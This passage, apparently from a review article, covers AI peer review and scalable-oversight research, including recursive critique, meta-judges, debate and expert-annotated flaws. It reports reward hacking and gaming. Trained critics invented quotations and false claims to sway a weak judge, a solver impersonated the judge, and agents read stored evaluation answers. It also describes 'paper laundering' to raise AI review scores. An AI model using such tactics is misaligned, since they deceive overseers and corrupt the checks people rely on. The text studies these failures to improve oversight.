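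This evidence is indirect because it concerns how models review papers, not how they judge reviews. But it suggests how a shared taste could affect the Harvard result. If GPT-5.5 would have noticed the same problems in a paper as Claude, it will judge that Claude's review found the right ones. Rewriting the human reviews or giving GPT-5.5 the full paper would not remove this bias.

Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers reuse stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A judge that sees one pair of reviews at a time can't detect this repetition, but an editor who used the same AI reviewer for every submission would soon notice it.

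However, AI judges do not always prefer AI-written critiques. In the earlier study of photo critiques, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 rarely preferred the small models' critiques to the human ones. GPT-5.5's near-unanimous preference for the AI reviews is therefore unlikely to be due entirely to bias towards AI writing, though such bias could have made a moderate advantage look overwhelming.

Human judges are the best check on preferences that models share. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, but they had not read the papers. Li argues that they could not judge a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as an author or reviewer would. An editor can tell whether a criticism is clear, specific and plausible, but may not know that the paper already answers it or that specialists would consider it unimportant.

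| Judge | Saw only the reviews | Also had the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AI preferred in 132 of 134 pairs | AI preferred in at least 132 of 134 pairs |
| Former editors | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgments | Not tested |

The untested combination matters most because it would show whether people who know the paper also prefer the AI review. The papers' authors would be obvious judges. Li concedes that they might choose whichever review requires less work from them, but regards a long review that misses the main scientific problems as much worse.

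Erz also passes on the criticisms that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. He does not dispute that models are good at reviewing, and he uses them to find problems in his own drafts. King and Worthington agree that extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence. They also disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, but this conflict of interest would more likely have biased them towards the human reviews.

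### Which humans?

A claim that a model is "better than human reviewers" depends heavily on which reviewers it is compared with. CriticGPT was compared with contractors, and its developers expected some programmers to outperform those contractors. In the CMU results, GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human review on 73.4% of papers, but matched or exceeded the top-rated one on just under half. Both comparisons used the same AI reviews, rated by the same scientists.

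Three other studies from 2026 used different baselines. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary reviews from a cardiology journal and kept the poor ones, because editors have to work with those too. The study collected 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and generated 41 AI reviews.

Two people then put all the reviews into one format, removing bullet points and other typical features of AI writing. The Harvard control instead made the human reviews look more like AI ones. Two editors, who did not know the source of each review, scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human ones averaged 11.4.

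Zancanaro and colleagues list five criteria on which the AI reviews did better: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. Their table also shows a statistically significant AI lead on a sixth, how well the reviewer understood the manuscript. The difference in politeness could be due to chance. The AI reviews' average scores were so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly distinguish a good AI review from an excellent one.

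The main measure was whether a review's recommendation matched the journal's decision. AI reviews matched it 68.3% of the time and human reviews 67.5%. This is a good result for the models, because the human reviews were part of the decision process. As with CriticBench, though, a matching verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the criticisms.

Baumann and colleagues found a larger difference at ICLR 2026, where some reviewers had submitted AI-generated reviews. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time for human reviews and 71% for AI ones. But only about a fifth of the reviews were AI-generated, so a paper's human average usually combined more reviews. Averaging more scores reduces noise, which would raise the human figure even if human and AI reviews were equally informative.

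In the second study, of articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, writing in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. Their study appeared months before the Harvard one, so ChatGPT's weaker results may partly reflect an older model. They also looked at the substance and range of the points raised, and a review can do poorly there while looking more polished than its rival.

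The third study, *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026), asked authors to compare AI and human reviews of their own papers. The human reviews came from Review Commons, a service that reviews papers independently of any journal, and the AI reviews came from qed, a commercial tool. The 109 authors who gave ratings rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, where the two were about equal.

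These authors knew their papers well, unlike the Harvard editors, but the comparison also differed in setting each AI review against the combined comments of several human reviewers, usually three. If each person finds 35% of a paper's important problems and the AI finds 50%, the AI finds more than any one person, but three people working independently would together find 1 − 0.65³ = 73%.

The authors also knew which review was AI-generated, and qed presented it as a tree of claims and gaps, unlike a referee's report. The tool was an early version with a training cutoff in October 2024. Lemberger and colleagues treat the ratings only as a sign of general trends. They had a stake in both sides, since Lemberger runs Review Commons and the other two founded qed.

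| Study | AI reviewer | Human side | Judge | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | One paid review | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Ordinary journal reviews | Two blinded editors | AI |
| Lemberger and colleagues | qed | Usually three reviews combined | The papers' authors | Human |
| CMU | GPT-5.2 | Best reviewer for each paper | Scientists in related fields | Human, narrowly, on whole reviews |

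AI reviews did best when judges didn't know which reviews were AI-written and compared each AI review with a single human one. They did worse when experts who knew the source compared them with several human reviewers, or with the best of several. Knowing the source can't fully explain the difference, because respondents at AAAI-26 also knew it and preferred the AI reviews on most measures. The studies also differed in their models, human baselines and judges, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

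### Why the correctness results point in opposite directions

The two studies disagree most about correctness. The Harvard audit found fewer mistakes in AI reviews than in human ones, while the CMU scientists found that GPT-5.2 was correct less often than the best human reviewer.

Part of the explanation is that the CMU study picked out the best of several human reviews for each paper, while the Harvard study did not. In the CMU ratings, the best human reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time and the worst 79.1%. The Harvard human reviewers were well paid and well regarded, and 84.1% of their assessed claims did not contradict the paper, which falls between the two CMU figures.

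The two studies also defined a mistake differently. The Harvard audit counted a claim as incorrect only if the paper contained evidence against it, and claims it could not verify stayed in the total without counting as errors. The CMU scientists could reject a criticism for any reason, even a slight doubt. Suppose a reviewer objects to a statistical method that specialists accept as standard. If the paper contains nothing to contradict the objection, the Harvard audit would not count it as an error, but a scientist in the field probably would.

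This difference in definition probably helps the models, since the CMU scientists complained most often that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. A tired human reviewer is more likely to overlook a detail late in a paper, and the Harvard audit detects such oversights.

The studies also differed in their models and working conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model the CMU scientists rated, and in the matched condition it worked only from the paper and the guidelines. The CMU reviewers had much longer inputs, which caused some of their mistakes. Running the CMU rating procedure on the Harvard reviews would show how much of the disagreement comes from the newer model and how much from how each study defined a mistake.

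### From better reviews to better papers

King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers. A review that wins a comparison may be harder to act on, or may lead an author to spend a month on a minor point. The study also does not show whether AI reviews would help editors choose what to publish, because rapidPeer tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner accepts the result as evidence that AI can help authors improve a paper, but thinks an accountable person should still decide whether the paper is important enough to publish.

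King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their papers, then submit the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor could also run a second AI review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers for difficult cases.

An experiment by Baumann and colleagues shows a risk in this plan. They gave a language model the text of a paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper without new experiments or human supervision. They call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

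Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or more emphatic wording. Many of the more substantive changes added interpretations that the paper's results did not support. Both rewriting models were from OpenAI, but Claude's scores also rose, usually by less than the OpenAI reviewers' scores. Keeping the prompt private would therefore offer limited protection, even if the editor used another company's model.

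The same problem would affect a revision test of the Harvard reviews. If an AI judge scored the revised papers, AI feedback might appear more helpful only because it led authors to write in a style the judge preferred. Experts would need to read both versions without knowing which review had guided the changes.

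## Recursive critique: who checks the rating of a critique

In the Harvard comparison, three former editors provided a check on GPT-5.5's ratings, but they had not read the papers. An expert who had read them would have been a better check, but someone would then have to decide whether the expert was right. Whenever the work is too hard for the rater, rating a critique runs into the same oversight problem that people hoped critiques would solve, because the rater has to judge the work as well. For example, nobody can say whether "the proof fails at step four" is a good criticism without forming an opinion about step four.

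### Recursive reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed working up from easy judgements to hard ones. In their scheme, recursive reward modeling, people first train an assistant, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a more capable system, A₂, which helps them judge A₃, and so on. Each assistant might help by summarizing, providing background information or answering a smaller question.

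Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes a long time, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, all of which are much narrower tasks than writing a novel. Another example is a model that writes research papers, with an assistant that reviews them. Leike and colleagues note that peer reviewers routinely assess such work, but the CMU scientists disagreed about which criticisms were significant, which suggests that reviewing is harder than it appears.

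The scheme works only if the assistants' jobs together cover everything that matters. If none of them checks the novel's ending, training may change the ending in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division leaves out.

They leave open whether errors accumulate. If each level introduces an error into 5% of judgements and no later level corrects it, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of judgements are free of error after five levels. The chain can stay reliable if each level catches most of the mistakes from the level below, and they suggest training models to look for such mistakes.

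### When a criticism is easier to check than the answer

Recursive reward modeling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues claim this for many tasks, but name yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They add that the assumption usually holds for these questions if the person also asks for an explanation.

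A verdict that an answer is wrong, or a label that a critique is helpful, is a yes-or-no answer, so checking it means doing the rater's work again. A critique that gives reasons is easier to check, but how much easier depends on the flaw.

Leike and colleagues draw an analogy with finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Similarly, a critique that names a faulty line and a test it fails is quick to check, because anyone can run the test. A critic's report that a program has no flaws can't be checked this way, because passing one test does not show that the program is correct, just as one failed route does not show that no route exists.

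Omissions are harder to confirm than faulty lines. If a critic claims that a paper never explains how it excluded participants, a reader can refute the claim by finding one passage but has to search the whole paper to confirm it. A diffuse flaw, such as an argument that relies slightly too much on weak evidence throughout, has no single passage to check. Other claims take expertise to check, such as GPT-5.2's complaint about missing details that CERN researchers normally keep internal.

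### True and false critiques can look the same

Suppose a critic objects that step four of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. Whether the quantity could be zero determines both whether the critique is good and whether the proof is flawed. A rater who cannot work this out will not learn it by reading the critique more carefully.

The fact that a critic objected may also carry no information. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), every model produced some criticism when asked to review a claim. A researcher read 100 of these reviews and found that 44 identified the claim's actual flaw, while the other 56 raised a different concern.

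When a critic objects to every answer, the rater learns something only by telling true objections from false ones. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and the rater accepts 70% of the true objections and 60% of the false ones. Once the rater accepts an objection, the probability that the answer is flawed is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%, barely higher than the 50% before.

### Experiments with critiques of critiques

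Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the hypothesis that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer, and that each further level of critique is easier again. Their 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, worked on 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects: English reading, Chinese reading, mathematics, civil service reasoning and visual puzzles.

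The experiment had up to four levels:

1. In a response, a person solves the question and explains the solution.
2. In a critique, a person compares two responses and gives an answer to the question.
3. In a critique of critiques, a person reads two responses and two critiques of them, then gives an answer.
4. In a third-order critique, a person also reads two critiques of critiques before answering.

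Accuracy at every level is the share of people's final answers that are correct. Like CriticBench, the experiment therefore scores a verdict and does not directly measure whether people could tell good critiques from bad ones.

Higher levels also use more labour. A critique of critiques requires five pieces of work: two responses, two critiques and the final judgement. The same effort could produce five responses, or two responses and three critiques, and a majority vote could then decide the answer. Wen and colleagues report both votes as controls. Averaged over the five subjects, the results are:

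| Level | Accuracy | Accuracy with equal total effort | Confidence (1–5) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 64.3% | 75.8% | 3.56 | 16.8 |
| Critique | 75.7% | 78.8% | 3.88 | 15.4 |
| Critique of critiques | 80.3% | 80.3% | 3.98 | 13.8 |

Most of the gain from critiquing critiques disappears when the comparison is a vote among several responses or critiques. A critique of critiques was 16 points more accurate than a single response, but only 4.5 points more accurate than a vote among five responses. It was 4.6 points more accurate than a single critique, but only 1.6 points more accurate than a vote among three critiques, a difference of one question in 64. By subject, the gain over the vote among critiques ranged from zero in Chinese reading to 4.0 points in mathematics, which is fewer than three questions. No subject showed a loss, but the gains are too small to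 rule out chance.

Wen and colleagues tested third-order critiques in two subjects. Accuracy was 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes using the same effort. Each difference is again about two questions.

Wen and colleagues also compared people with a simple count of the answers given at lower levels. People critiquing critiques beat this count by 3 to 9 points, which the researchers take as evidence of new insight. But the count weights early responses the same as the more accurate critiques, and copying one critique at random would also have beaten it, on average, in all five subjects.

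People were faster and more confident at the higher levels. This could be because the task had become easier, or because they simply accepted an answer when two critiques agreed on it.

### People judging a model's critiques of itself

In a second experiment, two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the responses and the lower-level critiques. The same participants then judged these responses and critiques on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most participants. The table shows results averaged across both models and both subjects.

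| What the person saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 39.1% | 2.71 | 22.8 |
| Two AI responses | 62.1% | 3.39 | 20.6 |
| AI responses and critiques | 64.5% | 3.60 | 19.7 |
| AI responses, critiques and critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 3.55 | 18.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from seeing the model's responses. The model's critiques added 2.3 points on average, and another level of critique added nothing. This experiment did not control for extra effort.

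Wen and colleagues emphasise that people were usually more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging, but this comparison favours people, because a person who sees two responses can choose the better one, while the model's accuracy is an average over single responses. A fairer comparison is between people and the same model judging the same material. On mathematics, people were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the model. On English, they did better in two comparisons and worse in two. The mathematics results are modest evidence that people can add something when they oversee a model that is better at the task than they are.

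The team left out questions that a model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. The second group matters greatly for oversight, because every response contains an error and the critiques may repeat it.

A test without people suggests what could happen in that case. Wen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 14B judge pairs of responses to questions it found difficult. It gave the right answer 98% of the time when both responses were right, 56% when one was right, and 1% when both were wrong. One level up, the figures were 97%, 56% and 2%. Extra levels mostly preserved answers that matched at the level below, including wrong ones.

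### Judges of judges

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys systems in which one model, the meta-judge, grades another model's judgements. In one system, several models score each judgement and discard those below a threshold, which raised precision by over 15% on a benchmark for judges. But discarding doubtful judgements leaves the hardest cases without a reliable judgement. Another project in the survey found that meta-judges showed modestly less position bias than single judges but were otherwise about as biased. The survey lists cost and shared biases among the remaining problems.

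People can check the judges directly. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators sorted judge models' criticisms of AI agents into three groups: spot on, right location but poor reasoning, and should not have flagged. Even with high reasoning effort, one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a precision of about 60% on coding tasks and 58% on simulated customer service, so someone who used its criticisms without checking them would often act on a bad one.

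Calibrating a judge against human labels may not solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still agreed on the same 12 of the original 15, it agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

### When ratings reward persuasion

Judge scores become less trustworthy when used as training rewards, as Wang and colleagues found when their critic began repeating itself. A critic rewarded for convincing a judge can also learn to make false claims more persuasive.

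Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model acted as the judge, reading each solution and critique and voting eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of "right" votes, and the critic's was the share of "wrong" votes. The critic therefore got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

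One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because the reward outweighed the instruction. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The team then limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The critic still learned to nitpick ambiguous wording, although this rarely won it a majority of votes.

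The critic became less honest when the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed. The paper describes these tactics but does not report what share of the critiques were false.

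A further experiment suggests that the critic resorted to persuasion for some reason other than a lack of knowledge. When Kenton and colleagues trained it as a classifier on the correct verdicts, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

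Similar behaviour can appear without a critic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimiser that found which terms a judge favoured and began every explanation with a paragraph full of them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model against its own judgements made its answers more acceptable to judges but no more accurate. After one round of training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers to questions where they had not unanimously accepted the model's earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer. A panel of judges from different model families would not have caught this change.

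### An opposing critic

One proposed remedy is to have two models argue against each other, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, this worked better than using the judge alone. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when there was a critic. Without one, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge's evaluations became more superficial.

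The solver's highest accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training used an answer key. The critic therefore produced (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45% of the improvement that the answer key did. Its critiques improved the solver's training even though many would have been poor guides for a reader.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the same idea without training. In three of five model pairings, the critic helped the judge accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read. These differences plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish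 a rule.

Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference in that study, but in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a reply from the solver helped when the judge was weak. Opposing arguments may also reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on one full AI output, but seemed to rely less on AI outputs when they saw two with contrasting judgements.

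### Flaws annotated by experts

Another remedy is to have experts record the flaws before anyone rates a critique. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets built this way, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. For the programming set, two programmers independently decided whether each program was correct and had to supply either a test that it failed or four tests that it passed. They then read model-written arguments for and against the program and marked any faults in the reasoning.

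The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct conclusion. The audit of CriticBench also found many poor critiques with correct verdicts.

The 2026 conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) tested whether models could find faults in arguments. One test contained only arguments with the right verdict and the wrong reasons, so it amounts to a test of critiquing critiques. The best model identified the recorded fault 40.1% of the time, compared with an expert baseline of 26.4%. On a wider set that also included arguments with wrong verdicts, the figures were 76.8% and 59.6%.

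Rating the reasons behind a correct verdict is evidently difficult, but the low human score also reflects a weakness in the answer key. The test used one annotator's explanation as the standard, though an argument can have several faults. Someone who described a different real fault would have lost the point. The result therefore does not measure how often models or people failed to find any real fault.

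Disagreement was also common in the surgery set. Two clinicians reviewed 2,383 sentences, and for 479 of them (20%) only one clinician objected. Expectations may also affect ratings. After the first 149 medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model fell from 69.1% on the earlier questions to 57.6% on the rest. The other clinicians' rate hardly changed, and the questions differed, so the warning may not have caused the drop.

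### Tests and answer keys

Running a test avoids some of these disagreements. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, however persuasively someone defends it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) similarly asked AI systems for numerical answers to physics problems to avoid needing a judge model to compare formulas.

Such checks cover only what someone can express as a test. They also need protection from the system under test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports early trials in which AI agents could access files containing the results of previous evaluations, and some read the answers.

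An answer key can also be wrong. For 97 of the 319 questions in the medical part of FindTheFlaws, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, although they typically spent about half an hour on each question. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or medical practice may differ between countries. FindTheFlaws excludes these questions from its main results.

*TheoPhysEval* gives a clearer example. Experts contributed 50 unpublished research problems with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, but at first it appeared to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

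A critic that had pointed out those errors would have lost points for inventing flaws. The problem grows as models improve. If a key is wrong on 4% of problems and a model on 2%, and they are never wrong on the same problem, two-thirds of their disagreements come from errors in the key. Rechecking disagreements, as the physicists did, corrects those errors but cannot reveal mistakes that the key and the model share.

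### Whether people judge better with help

The most direct test of a critique is whether reading it helps people judge the original work more accurately. This test doesn't require anyone to rate the critique. A persuasive false critique should make people less accurate, while a true but trivial one should leave their judgement unchanged. McAleese and colleagues ran this kind of test with competition programs and found no significant benefit.

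The comparison should include simply following the AI critic's verdict. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and 80% with a critic whose own verdict is right 85% of the time. The critic helped, but they would have done better by deferring to it. They would contribute something only if they caught some of its errors.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of oversight with explanations rather than critiques. In one study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. This gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. In another study, people researched the model's answers online, and some also received research guidance from the model. The guidance had no overall benefit,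 and both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Rising confidence, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, is therefore weak evidence that people are judging better.

Averages can also hide which questions the help works on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence into 46 that it answered correctly and 76 that it answered wrongly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. The gain on those it got wrong was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. An oversight method has to help with the questions the AI gets wrong, because people could answer the others correctly by following the AI.

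Measuring accuracy still requires knowing the right answers. Researchers often use a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts judge the work with AI help and experts score their judgements. The results may not carry over to work that experts cannot judge either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier success and found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

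When nobody knows the right answer, agreement between raters can be a misleading substitute. In a very small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they all relied on the same critique.
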